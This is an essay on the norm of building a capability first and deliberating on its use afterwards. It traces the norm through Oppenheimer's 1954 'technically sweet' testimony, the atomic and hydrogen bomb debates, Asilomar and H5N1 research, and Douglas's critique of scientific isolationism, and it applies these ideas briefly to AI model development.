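# Building first and deliberating afterwards as a norm of technical work

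## The norm and its two parts

Building first and deliberating afterwards is a norm of technical work under which people develop a capability and only then deliberate on whether and how anyone should use it. The best-known statement of the norm comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. He told a government board on 13 April 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it", and you argue over what to do with it only once it works. In artificial intelligence, developers likewise usually train a model before deciding who may use it and for what.

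### The 1954 statement

The hearing concerned Oppenheimer's security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran American nuclear work, suspended the clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after four weeks of closed sessions the following spring. (The decision no longer stands. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the energy secretary vacated it in December 2022.)

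The Commission's general manager made the charges in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). It dealt mostly with alleged Communist associations but ended with the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had strongly opposed its development from the autumn of 1949, first "on moral grounds", and also by claiming that it was not feasible, that facilities and staff were lacking, and that it was politically undesirable. He added that Oppenheimer had continued to oppose the project after it became national policy.

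So Oppenheimer was answering a charge that he had resisted a weapon. His own lawyer, Lloyd K. Garrison, had asked him about his years as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the Commission. In October 1949 the committee had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which its members called "the super". The famous sentence is on page 266 of the typed transcript, and *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints it with the surrounding testimony. Oppenheimer had just told the board that the committee gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. He explained that the members objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it was impossible to make.

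He then considered whether the committee would have given the same advice in 1949 if it had known of the much better design ideas that physicists had by early 1951. He said that speculation on this was not very meaningful, but he gave his view. After the sentence about technical sweetness, he applied the point to the atomic bomb. He did not think that anybody had opposed making it, and he said that the debates about what to do with it came after it was made. He could not easily imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if its signers had known of the later ideas. He added that other members might disagree and that the board could ask them.

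In context, then, Oppenheimer was describing an exception to the norm. The committee had deliberated before anyone could build the hydrogen bomb, and he was suggesting that it might not have done so, or not in the same spirit, if the design had been more attractive. Later that day he gave a different reason for the same conclusion. He said that with the technical knowledge that came later, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. This second reason concerns rivals rather than the appeal of the design, and the famous explanation is not obviously the better of the two.

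His claim about the atomic bomb, that "nobody opposed it", leaves out a good deal. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, cites evidence that several participants and potential participants in the wartime bomb project worried enough about misuse to doubt whether they should take part. Doubt is weaker than opposition, so both accounts can be true.

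### Two parts that can come apart

The first part of the norm is an order of events, in which people build a capability before debating it. The second is a division of moral labor, which gives different moral responsibilities to different people or institutions. Here, makers build the capability and others decide on its use.

Oppenheimer's sentence contains only the order of events, since the "you" who goes ahead is the same "you" who argues afterwards. The division of moral labor appears in what he told the Commission about his committee's conduct after January 1950, when President Truman decided in favor of the hydrogen bomb. The members turned at once to the technical problems and, by his account, never again asked whether the policy was wise.

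Other scientists have stated the division more bluntly. Douglas quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who objected when *Time* magazine ran a story on cruise missiles in its science section. Guillemin wrote that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". He separates science from engineering, so on his view an engineer who builds a missile has to think about what it is for. Oppenheimer's committee instead separated technical advisers, several of whom had built bombs, from the government. A defense of the division that works for Guillemin's pure scientist may therefore not work for someone who makes weapons or AI models.

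Hans Bethe built first and still accepted responsibility for how his work was used. He headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and he testified at the same hearing that he was "unhappy to admit" how little attention he had paid to moral questions while the work lasted. He and his colleagues had a hard job to do, and they started to think about what the bomb implied only when it fell on Japan, or perhaps a little before. Bethe said the scientists then generally believed that they might have made themselves responsible for incredible destruction in the future, and that they had to explain the weapon to the public and press for an international agreement to eliminate it.

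Biologists did the reverse in 1974, when leading researchers suspended some of their work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources, until they could assess the hazards. In February 1975, scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with the potential biohazards. The researchers themselves were deliberating before they built further, but they left the question of biological warfare almost entirely to others. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organizers knew that biological warfare worried many of those attending but ruled it out as a topic. They feared an alarmist reaction and argued that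 the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the matter. The statement that accompanied the final declaration addressed biological warfare only weakly. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

### Description, permission or recommendation

Oppenheimer's sentence can be read in three ways. As a description, it means that technical people solve an attractive problem when they see one and argue about it later. As a permission, it means that they do nothing wrong by working this way. As a recommendation, it means that they ought to work this way, perhaps because nobody can argue sensibly about something that does not exist yet.

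The norm can be read as a description, a permission or a recommendation, and each reading needs different support. A survey showing that most engineers deliberate first would refute the description but not the permission. Someone can also accept the description and deplore the practice. The recommendation needs the most support, because its defender must show that building first leads to better results than the alternatives, or is at least the better policy given what people can know at the time.

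Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, reads Oppenheimer's sentence as a permission. He grants that it is ostensibly a pure description, but argues that Oppenheimer meant it partly to defuse moral criticism, and so must have meant that scientists should, or at least may, go ahead and argue later. The inference is natural, because "everybody does it" answers a moral complaint only if there is nothing wrong with doing it.

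The scientist has permission to skip what Douglas calls a *use assessment*, which means working out the likely uses of a piece of knowledge and judging, partly on that basis, whether one may proceed. He calls the view that scientific decisions need no such moral appraisal *scientific isolationism*, and he rejects it for cases where the risk of misuse is clear and severe.

Douglas somewhat misreads the occasion, however, by taking Oppenheimer to be justifying his work on the atomic bomb. In the transcript, Oppenheimer is explaining the advice his committee gave in 1949. The moral complaint before the board, made by Nichols, was that he had too many scruples about a weapon, rather than too few. To make his point, Oppenheimer only had to describe how physicists behave. If they go ahead with sweet designs, his committee would probably have gone ahead with one.

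There is still some evidence that he thought the practice permissible. He was defending his fitness for government service, and would hardly have explained himself by a habit he thought disgraceful. He also introduced the remark with "it is my judgment in these things", which would be an odd way to introduce a bare observation. There is less evidence that he recommended the practice. The nearest he came was saying later that day that, with better knowledge, "we should have recommended that we go ahead full steam", and "should" there may just be the older first-person form of "would".

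People who borrow Robert Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" have often needed a justification for going ahead more than he did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, used to paraphrase it when people asked how he could work on technology that might be dangerous. He no longer gives that answer.

### Four decisions in a technical project

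"Go ahead and do it" runs together choices that people can make separately, at different times and on different grounds. Any technical project involves at least four:

1. whether to pursue it, by putting people and money into finding out if the thing can work;
2. whether to complete it, by carrying on until there is a working capability;
3. whether to share it, by publishing it, selling it or giving others access;
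4. how to use it: for what purposes, in whose hands and within what limits.

Building first means taking the decisions to pursue and to complete before deliberating on use.

The General Advisory Committee distinguished pursuit from completion. It encouraged Los Alamos to study the hydrogen bomb in 1947 and 1948 but later opposed an all-out effort to make one. Bethe gave a reason why this distinction matters. Early in 1950, he favored one more attempt at an agreement with the Soviet Union, and he thought countries might find it easier to renounce a weapon that did not yet exist than one that did. But sometimes people must complete a technology to learn what there is to argue about. Oppenheimer testified that, with this design, nobody could know whether the weapon worked until somebody had built and tested it.

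Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, created variants of H5N1, a bird flu virus, that passed through the air between ferrets and so perhaps could between people. The work was dual-use, meaning that it had both morally desirable and undesirable uses. As Douglas recounts, a debate followed over whether journals should publish the papers in full. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop making more transmissible strains for 60 days, and the voluntary pause lasted a year. They had built first, but the debate over sharing the finished work led them to reconsider whether to do more of it.

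### The four decisions in AI

AI models now in wide use consist of very large sets of numbers called weights. A program combines a model's weights with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through a training run rather than by hand. The run is a long computation that repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its outputs fall short of a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, a run can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Developers usually then do further training runs on the same model to make it follow instructions, use software tools or refuse certain requests.

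At the end, the developer has a set of files. Anyone who copies them, with or without the developer's consent, has the model and can run it on suitable computers without paying for the training.

The company's own staff may use the model, for instance to write software or help develop its successor. This is internal deployment, and it can happen before release or without one. Release means making the model available outside the company. The developer can offer it as a service, so that customers send requests to the company's computers and the weights stay there, or it can publish the weights for others to download. The company can restrict or shut down a service, but it cannot recall published weights.

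| Decision | H5N1 research | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Begin experiments on transmissibility | Plan and start a training run |
| Complete | Obtain a virus that spreads through the air | Finish the run and any further training |
| Share | Publish the papers in full | Release the model as a service or publish its weights |
| Use | Apply the knowledge to public health, or to weapons | Deploy the model internally; set and enforce terms for customers; put it to work |

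The fit is imperfect, mainly because of internal deployment. A company can use a model internally before sharing it with anyone. The developer is then also the user, so while the model stays inside the company, there may be no outside party to whom its makers could leave the decision. It is also unclear when a model is complete, because a developer can keep training one that is already in use. And because thieves can copy a model's weights, a company that finishes a model and decides not to share it has still created something that others may obtain.

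### What evidence can show about the norm

Several kinds of evidence bear on the norm as a description of what people do. Historical records can establish who decided what, and in which order. Case histories can prove that people have sometimes deliberated first, or held back what they had built, but a handful of cases is little evidence of how common that is. Interviews and surveys reach more people but rely on what they say about themselves. An experiment can isolate whether work already done changes a person's later judgment, though usually with stakes far below those of a bomb. Company and legal documents are good evidence of what a developer has promised or must do, but weaker evidence of what it does. Reading the norm as a permission requires philosophical argument, and reading it as a recommendation requires some account of consequences. Formal models can help with the latter by showing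 when waiting is better, given assumptions about costs, rivals and what one learns by building.

The Commission cut the classified passages from the verbatim transcript it published in 1954, and the public had to wait sixty years for the full text. The typist also misheard some words. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, page 281, fifteen pages after the sentence about technical sweetness, quotes Oppenheimer as saying that you can't make "an anomalous rise twice". The author Philip Stern reported that the word transcribed as "anomalous" was "omelet".

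## What the atomic and hydrogen bomb records show

Oppenheimer's account of the atomic bomb, that people made it first and debated it afterwards, fits most of the scientists at Los Alamos. It fits less well in Chicago, where several project scientists argued about the bomb's use five weeks before the first test, and in Washington, where two senior administrators were warning of an arms race in 1944. Physicists argued over the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, for years before anyone had a workable design, and the argument died down around the time they found one.

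### Los Alamos after Germany dropped out

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, so they had reason to reconsider when that fear ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did so. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When it became evident toward the end of that year that the Germans had given up their own project, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

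The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity. His colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and felt they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some were willing to wait until the war with Japan was over because they believed the bomb would save American lives. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all of them as a minority with a social conscience. The majority, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were "quite content" to let others decide what became of it.

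On this account, different people held the two parts of the norm, building first and deliberating afterwards. The scientists who wanted the test to come before the debate expected to join the debate, but the majority did not expect to take part in it at any stage.

Rotblat wrote his account forty years later, after a long career of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he relied on conversations, some of which took place long after the war. His estimate of what the majority thought is the weakest part. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not learn that he had left on principle, and under such rules he could not easily tell whether a colleague was indifferent or keeping his doubts to himself.

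Rotblat's point about waiting for the test is better supported, because Hans Bethe's testimony in the transcript that Polenberg edited agrees with it. Bethe dated his own moral thinking to the bombing of Japan or shortly before, an admission that did him no credit. The two recollections differ a little. In Rotblat's account, the colleagues driven by curiosity had thought about the moral question enough to postpone it, while Bethe said that he and his colleagues had hardly thought about it.

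Some people in Washington deliberated before the atomic bomb was tested. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb dispute drawn largely from archives, describes the efforts of Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant. In 1944 they feared a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted the government to approach Moscow before the war ended. They failed to persuade the government, and they hid their doubts from the scientists building the bomb.

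### Two documents of June 1945

In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. The physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer served as its Scientific Panel. Germany had surrendered, and the first test was due in July.

On 11 June seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's branch in Chicago, completed a report on the bomb's political implications. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that "we cannot take the same attitude now", because the danger was so much greater. They claimed no authority on policy, but felt obliged to speak because they were among a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".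 That is a good reply to anyone who would leave the question to society, because the public had not been told there was anything to decide.

The Franck Report argued that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. The report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It said the United States might then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

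The report also argues that America should delay revealing the bomb even if no agreement was possible, because revealing it would immediately start an arms race. In five or six years, America could have a substantial stockpile while its rivals were still unsure whether such a weapon worked.

Franck and colleagues anticipated two arguments for using the bomb because it existed. The first was that scientists had started the project themselves and could hardly object to trying out the result. Franck's group replied that the scientists had hurried because they feared Germany. The second was that taxpayers would want a return on their money, an early case of the sunk-cost argument. The group pointed out that America held large stocks of poison gas without using them, and thought the public would understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies.

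The Scientific Panel gave its own advice on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members reported that their colleagues disagreed, with some favoring a purely technical demonstration and others the military use most likely to make Japan surrender. The panel leaned toward the second group. Its members could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph they wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

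The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice. Physicists could estimate how large an explosion a demonstration would produce, but whether it would end the war depended on how the Japanese government interpreted it, and the panel had just given an opinion on that. Stimson's committee had asked for that opinion, so the panel was not intruding, but it was helping to make the decision while disclaiming any authority over it. The panel was less modest elsewhere. According to Galison and Bernstein, in another report dated the same day it put research on thermonuclear weapons first among its postwar recommendations and suggested that a billion dollars a year of federal money "seems appropriate" for atomic work.

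Neither document had much effect. The Interim Committee had recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning, and it reaffirmed this on 21 June. The panel's advice on use therefore supported a course the committee had already chosen. The panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used and inviting their suggestions, but President Truman only mentioned to Stalin, at the Potsdam conference in July, that America had a new weapon of unusual force.

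The project's authorities kept the Chicago report secret and censored it in ink. The report had said that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone", and the censor changed this to a milder phrase about "considerations, merely, of military tactics". The censor also blotted out a sentence just after the passage on why scientists had built the bomb.

The Franck Report shows that some project scientists, though not necessarily many, debated the bomb's use before the test. Oppenheimer's 1954 account left this out. By the time of the report, the Chicago scientists had finished most of their share of the work, while those at Los Alamos were still working toward the test. The Chicago scientists may have deliberated earlier partly because they finished building earlier, which would make them less of an exception to the norm than they appear.

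### What Oppenheimer said in public and in private

On 2 November 1945, soon after he stepped down as director, Oppenheimer spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. He listed the reasons people had given for making the bomb, including fear of Germany, the hope of shortening the war, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He accepted them all, but said that the underlying reason was "an organic necessity". A scientist, he said, believes that it is good to learn how the world works, and good to give mankind the greatest possible power to control the world and deal with it according to its own lights and values.

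This is a broad version of the division of moral labor, in which mankind decides on use. But the scientists had turned the bomb over to one government, which used it before most of mankind had heard of it, and Oppenheimer had advised that government on its use. Much of his speech was about the need for international control, so he was not telling his audience to keep out of politics.

In private, Oppenheimer had just recommended against handing over all possible power. In August 1945 the Scientific Panel, on which he served, had told Stimson that the technical prospects for a hydrogen bomb were "quite favorable", but in late September it advised against developing one. Galison and Bernstein report that Compton, summing up the panel's view, wrote that its members would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster that such a weapon would cause. Compton suggested reconsidering in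 about ten years, when an international government might make the weapon safe or unnecessary.

Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, told his staff on 1 October that they could not avoid finding out whether the weapon was feasible. He compared nuclear energy to cancer, which people study without wanting to catch it. He recommended building first because "only by building something do you actually finally determine feasibility", and because people needed to know how terrible the weapon was. He also thought another test explosion "might even be FUN".

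### The committee that deliberated first

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, such as those of uranium. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light ones, and its power has no natural upper limit because its makers can always add fuel. The early plan was to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to the hundreds of millions of degrees needed to ignite it. Adding tritium, a still heavier form, would lower the temperature needed, but tritium was very hard to produce, and making it took up reactors that could otherwise produce material for atomic bombs.

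A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 concluded that a hydrogen bomb would probably work, and that only a full test could prove it. Little work followed over the next few years. Edward Teller, who had wanted the weapon since 1942, later counted three senior physicists who worked on it between 1947 and 1949. One spent eight months on it, another spent one month, and Teller spent about two.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Lawrence and others then pressed for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 28–30 October.

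Galison and Bernstein quote the diary of the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who attended on the Saturday. He recorded Fermi's view that "one must explore it and do it", and that this would not foreclose the question of whether to use the weapon. This is the norm Oppenheimer stated more than four years later. By Sunday Fermi had abandoned it. He and Isidor Rabi wrote that the weapon's very existence would endanger humanity, and that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

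Oppenheimer changed his mind that month too. On 21 October he had written to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Nine days later he helped write the advice against the bomb. No new calculation had made it look worse in the meantime. Conant had firmly opposed it on moral grounds, and Oppenheimer later said that Conant's influence had changed his mind.

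The committee objected that nobody could do useful experiments short of a full test, that the hydrogen bomb might destroy no more area per dollar than atomic bombs did, and that it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, whatever the Soviets did, as an example that might limit the totality of war. Fermi and Rabi wanted the country to invite others to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought existing detection methods would very probably reveal a test by anyone who cheated.

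Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee and president of the California Institute of Technology, compared the economics of hydrogen and atomic bombs in December. The hydrogen bomb would release about 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so the new bomb would destroy 100 times the area (1,000^(2/3)). Few targets were that large, and DuBridge thought 30 atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic one. Each hydrogen bomb would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore replace about 30 atomic bombs while using the resources for eight. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge put the saving at a factor of two or three. He thought that was too little to justify a weapon good only for annihilating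 large cities.

The committee had deliberated first, but in one rushed weekend, and it left gaps in its reasoning. Its members did not explain why they had supported slow work on the same bomb since early 1947. As Galison and Bernstein point out, they came to oppose the bomb absolutely only when other people demanded speed.

### Truman's order and the new design

The Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have it and the United States not to. Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon official who dealt with the Commission, conceded in November that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it, but he said that having a weapon always led to new ideas for its use. A division of moral labor assumes that somebody else is deliberating, but here the military expected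 to start once the scientists had delivered the weapon.

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to state that the president was deferring any decision on producing the weapon, but Johnson objected and the sentence was removed. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for production without waiting to find out whether the bomb would work. By then he had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

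Oppenheimer described to the board the committee's silence about ethics after the January decision. That silence was partly involuntary, because Truman had barred the government's advisers from discussing the subject in public. Lilienthal said the meeting where he broke the news was "like a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign, and Lilienthal urged them to stay.

Other scientists kept arguing. Twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe, called for a pledge that America would never use the weapon first. Bethe told Bradbury that developing it was morally wrong and that he would not discuss it. In March Teller published an appeal for physicists to return to the weapons laboratories. He wrote that it was the job of the American people and their representatives, not scientists, to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use one. The previous autumn, Teller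 had helped convince members of Congress that the country should build it.

After the Korean War began in June 1950, open opposition faded. Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult, but hoped the weapon would prove impossible. For a time it looked as though it might, because calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that burning deuterium would go out. In November the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones. A year earlier, DuBridge had put the number at eight. Ulam remembered that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties".

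Teller and Ulam found a way around the problems with earlier hydrogen bomb designs in early 1951. Their secret report of 9 March proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density, whereas the older designs had relied on heating it. Teller proposed using the radiation from the explosion to do this. By early April he had a design for a new type of bomb that seemed likely to be practical and fairly cheap. When the Atomic Energy Commission and its advisers reviewed the program at Princeton in June, Oppenheimer, by Teller's account, supported the design warmly. Bethe joined the project, and Fermi and Rabi did some work on it.

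### How far the moral objections rested on the technical ones

Galison and Bernstein call the new design the real turning point for most of the scientists. Oppenheimer gave the board much the same account on 16 April 1954, in testimony that Polenberg reprints. He said that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", whereas the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing", which you could argue you did not want even if you could have it. This sounds close to a confession that the committee could hold to its scruples only because the 1949 design was poor.

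Documents from the time suggest that moral objections to the hydrogen bomb were more than technical doubts in disguise. If they had been only that, they should have grown stronger as the bomb's prospects worsened. But the panel objected in September 1945, weeks after calling the technical prospects favorable, and the committee objected in October 1949 while giving the bomb a better than even chance. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe also described the autumn of 1949 as a time of technical optimism, though he said later calculations showed that optimism to be poorly founded. By late 1950, when the bomb looked least promising, most of the open opposition had already subsided, a change better explained by the Korean War than by any calculation.

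The new design did change the danger from a rival. Bethe had said all along that he might work on the bomb if the Soviets seemed likely to get it first. Once he thought an American bomb was a technical certainty, he assumed the race had begun. Fermi and Rabi had made their renunciation depend on other countries joining it. None of the three had to give up a moral principle to change sides in 1951, because each had opposed the bomb on a condition that no longer held.

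The six who had wanted to renounce the weapon outright could less easily change their position. Conant does not seem to have changed his at all. When his term on the committee ended in June 1952, he wrote in his diary that he was leaving "a bad business now threatening to become really bad!!" Oppenheimer also kept trying to stop the government from going ahead, even after physicists had found the "technically sweet" design. In 1952 he served with Bush on a State Department panel that tried to head off the first full-scale test of a hydrogen device, hoping the two powers could agree to ban such tests. The panel found no support in Washington, and the test took place on 1 November, a year and a half after the design was found.

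The technical doubts probably mattered less directly, by making it seem that the country would lose little if it renounced the weapon. On DuBridge's figures, it would give up a modest saving on a weapon it hardly needed. After the spring of 1951, it would be giving up a powerful and affordable weapon that the Soviets could presumably build as well. People can sincerely hold a moral objection and still drop it when keeping it means giving up more. Because the new design came during the Korean War, we cannot tell from the records how much of the change was due to the design and how much to the war.

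### Testimony given under accusation

The 1954 hearing gave almost everyone who testified a reason to remember selectively. Oppenheimer was accused of obstructing the hydrogen bomb. The idea of technical sweetness helped him by explaining why he had opposed a poor design in 1949 and welcomed a good one in 1951, whereas dwelling on 1952 would not have helped him.

Oppenheimer made a still more convenient claim when the Commission's lawyer questioned him about Hiroshima. He said that he had not been in a policymaking position at Los Alamos, and that "I would have done anything that I was asked to do" if he had thought it technically feasible. That may have been true of him as director of a laboratory, but he had also signed the memorandum of 16 June 1945, which advised the government on that policy. He was using the division of moral labor as a defense after the event, and it misdescribed his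 role.

Other witnesses had their own stakes. All eight who testified against Oppenheimer had favored the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Accounts of the Teller–Ulam design's origin also split along partisan lines. Bethe maintained that it came from a series of accidents, so a larger effort would not have produced it sooner. Teller presented it as a natural outgrowth of earlier work, which implied that Los Alamos had wasted years. Galison and Bernstein observe that Teller's opponents therefore praised his genius while he played it down.

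The two historians warn that relying on the transcript has led people to sort the scientists into two fixed camps. Letters and minutes show that the scientists' views shifted much more than this suggests. Fermi favored the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in September 1945, favored it again in 1947, opposed it in October 1949 and worked on it after Truman's decision. These changes are hard to reconcile with any single rule about when technical people deliberate.

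Papers written at the time also have gaps. Secrecy limited what people would put in writing, and some later edited what they had written. When Lilienthal published his diary, he removed the words "on moral grounds" from his note of Conant's opposition in October 1949.

Oppenheimer spoke about that meeting again in a 1957 interview with Warner Schilling, when he faced no charges. He suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He recalled that the committee's report had surprised his secretary because it departed from his earlier position, and that she had predicted it would get him into a lot of trouble.

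## Arguments for and against leaving use to others

According to Rotblat, most of the scientists at Los Alamos were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used. Philosophers have asked whether it is acceptable to make something dangerous and leave its use to others, though they usually write about scientific knowledge rather than weapons. Thomas Douglas examines four defenses of doing so and rejects all but a small part of one.

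### What an isolationist has to defend

Douglas starts from what he calls the dual-use problem. A scientist faces it when her project would create or spread dual-use knowledge and the risk of misuse is serious enough that she cannot be sure it is permissible to go ahead. She can try to resolve the problem with a use assessment, or try to escape it, for instance by finding a way to prevent misuse without losing the benefits. A scientific isolationist holds that she does not have to do either.

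Isolationism is easily confused with what Douglas calls scientific libertarianism, the view that the state should leave scientists alone. A libertarian can object when a government censors a journal article. But libertarianism doesn't cover how a scientist should decide whether to submit an article that she is legally free to publish.

Full isolationists hold that no person or institution deciding on a project, whether a scientist, a university or a government, ever has to assess the likely uses of the knowledge at stake. Restricted isolationists exempt only individual researchers and research groups from this duty, and Oppenheimer and Guillemin may have meant nothing stronger. Only the restricted version allows for a division of moral labor, because under the full version nobody has to assess the uses.

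Douglas argues against full isolationism by comparing knowledge with other tools. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider misuse before making certain weapons or selling them to certain customers. They would expect the same of a firm whose components go mainly into harmless products but could also go into weapons, a firm whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illicit drugs, and the governments that regulate these firms. Arms manufacturers sometimes reply that they do not intend the misuse and that someone else is directly responsible for it. Douglas grants that this may weaken their obligation but doubts that it removes it. Since knowledge is also a tool, he concludes that anyone who wants to exempt it needs a special reason.

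A rifle manufacturer can turn away a customer, whereas a scientist who publishes a method gives it to everyone who can read it. This makes the likely uses harder to predict, but it also makes it more important to think before publishing, because the scientist can't refuse anyone afterwards.

### Valuable knowledge and uncertain uses

Some scientists have defended their work by saying that knowledge is valuable in itself. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that scientific work must be done "for itself, for the beauty of science", and pointed out that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. Douglas accepts that knowledge may have this value. But it would justify ignoring how knowledge is used only if it always outweighed everything else, and in that case society should pay for health care and schools only so far as they help science.

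Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, gives a blunter counterexample. Controlled tests on human beings would be the best way to learn what chemicals do to the body, yet nobody would hand over their children for them. Curie's example of radium does not help the isolationist either. She offered it as proof that research that looks useless may benefit humanity, but anyone who counts unforeseen benefits in favor of research must also count unforeseen harms against it.

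A second defense appeals to uncertainty. Oppenheimer made this argument in a 1947 lecture better known for his remark that physicists "have known sin". In the published text, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his research may eventually produce for other people, except that it will produce knowledge if it is sound.

Thomas Douglas traces the uncertainty to two sources: researchers do not know what they will find, and they do not know who will use the results or how. This does not make use assessments futile. Terrorists are more likely to use a piece of biology when it offers a clear route to a weapon and some group is known to want one than when neither is true. The uncertainty also shrinks as work gets closer to a product. Oppenheimer's claim is plausible for a physicist studying cosmic rays in 1947, but hardly for the staff of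 Los Alamos in 1944, who knew that they were making a bomb.

An isolationist can still argue that assessing the uses of every experiment and paper would leave scientists much less time for science, and that the assessments might not be worth much. Thomas Douglas suggests that a specialist agency could do most of the assessment and advise scientists, journal editors and officials. Rough rules would also take little time to apply, such as the rule that research with obvious applications in war is more likely than other research to have military uses.

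He then compares the scientist with a government deciding whether to let its arms industry sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Nobody can foresee where the weapons will be in twenty years, but few people would say the government may therefore ignore the question. The comparison shows that uncertainty is not an automatic excuse, but forecasts of scientific use may still be poor, and people who act on bad forecasts may stop useful research as often as harmful research. How much weight an uncertain forecast deserves depends on the odds and on what would be lost by waiting, both of which formal models can represent.

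### Whether one person's restraint makes a difference

Restricted isolationists also argue that there is no point in a scientist assessing the uses of her work, because if she holds back, somebody else will soon do the same work. Thomas Douglas says he is not qualified to judge the facts this depends on, but he offers the year-long pause in H5N1 bird flu research as evidence against it. The notice that ended the pause had 40 authors, any of whom could have gone back to work at any time because the pause was voluntary. Douglas infers that each scientist who held to it helped to delay the research by up to a year, and he thinks delays of months or years might be long enough for governments to write new rules or for others to develop defenses.

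The pause is better evidence about groups than about individuals. Each participant mattered while the agreement held, because one defector might have ended it. But a scientist who had stopped alone might have delayed nothing. The case is also a fairly easy test of the argument, because the field was small enough for its leading members to agree, and they were giving up only further experiments after the two groups had already made transmissible viruses. Bethe, by contrast, refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but changed his mind once he assumed that a race with the Soviet Union had begun.

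Douglas has two replies that do not depend on the pause. First, later discoveries build on earlier ones, so a slight delay now may grow into a larger one across several fields. Second, a scientist may have reason not to join a group that does wrong even if her own contribution makes no difference, much as many people think they should limit their carbon emissions even though no single person's emissions change the climate. In the second reply, Douglas grants the isolationist's factual claim but denies that it matters. This will persuade only people who think that taking part in a wrong is bad in itself.

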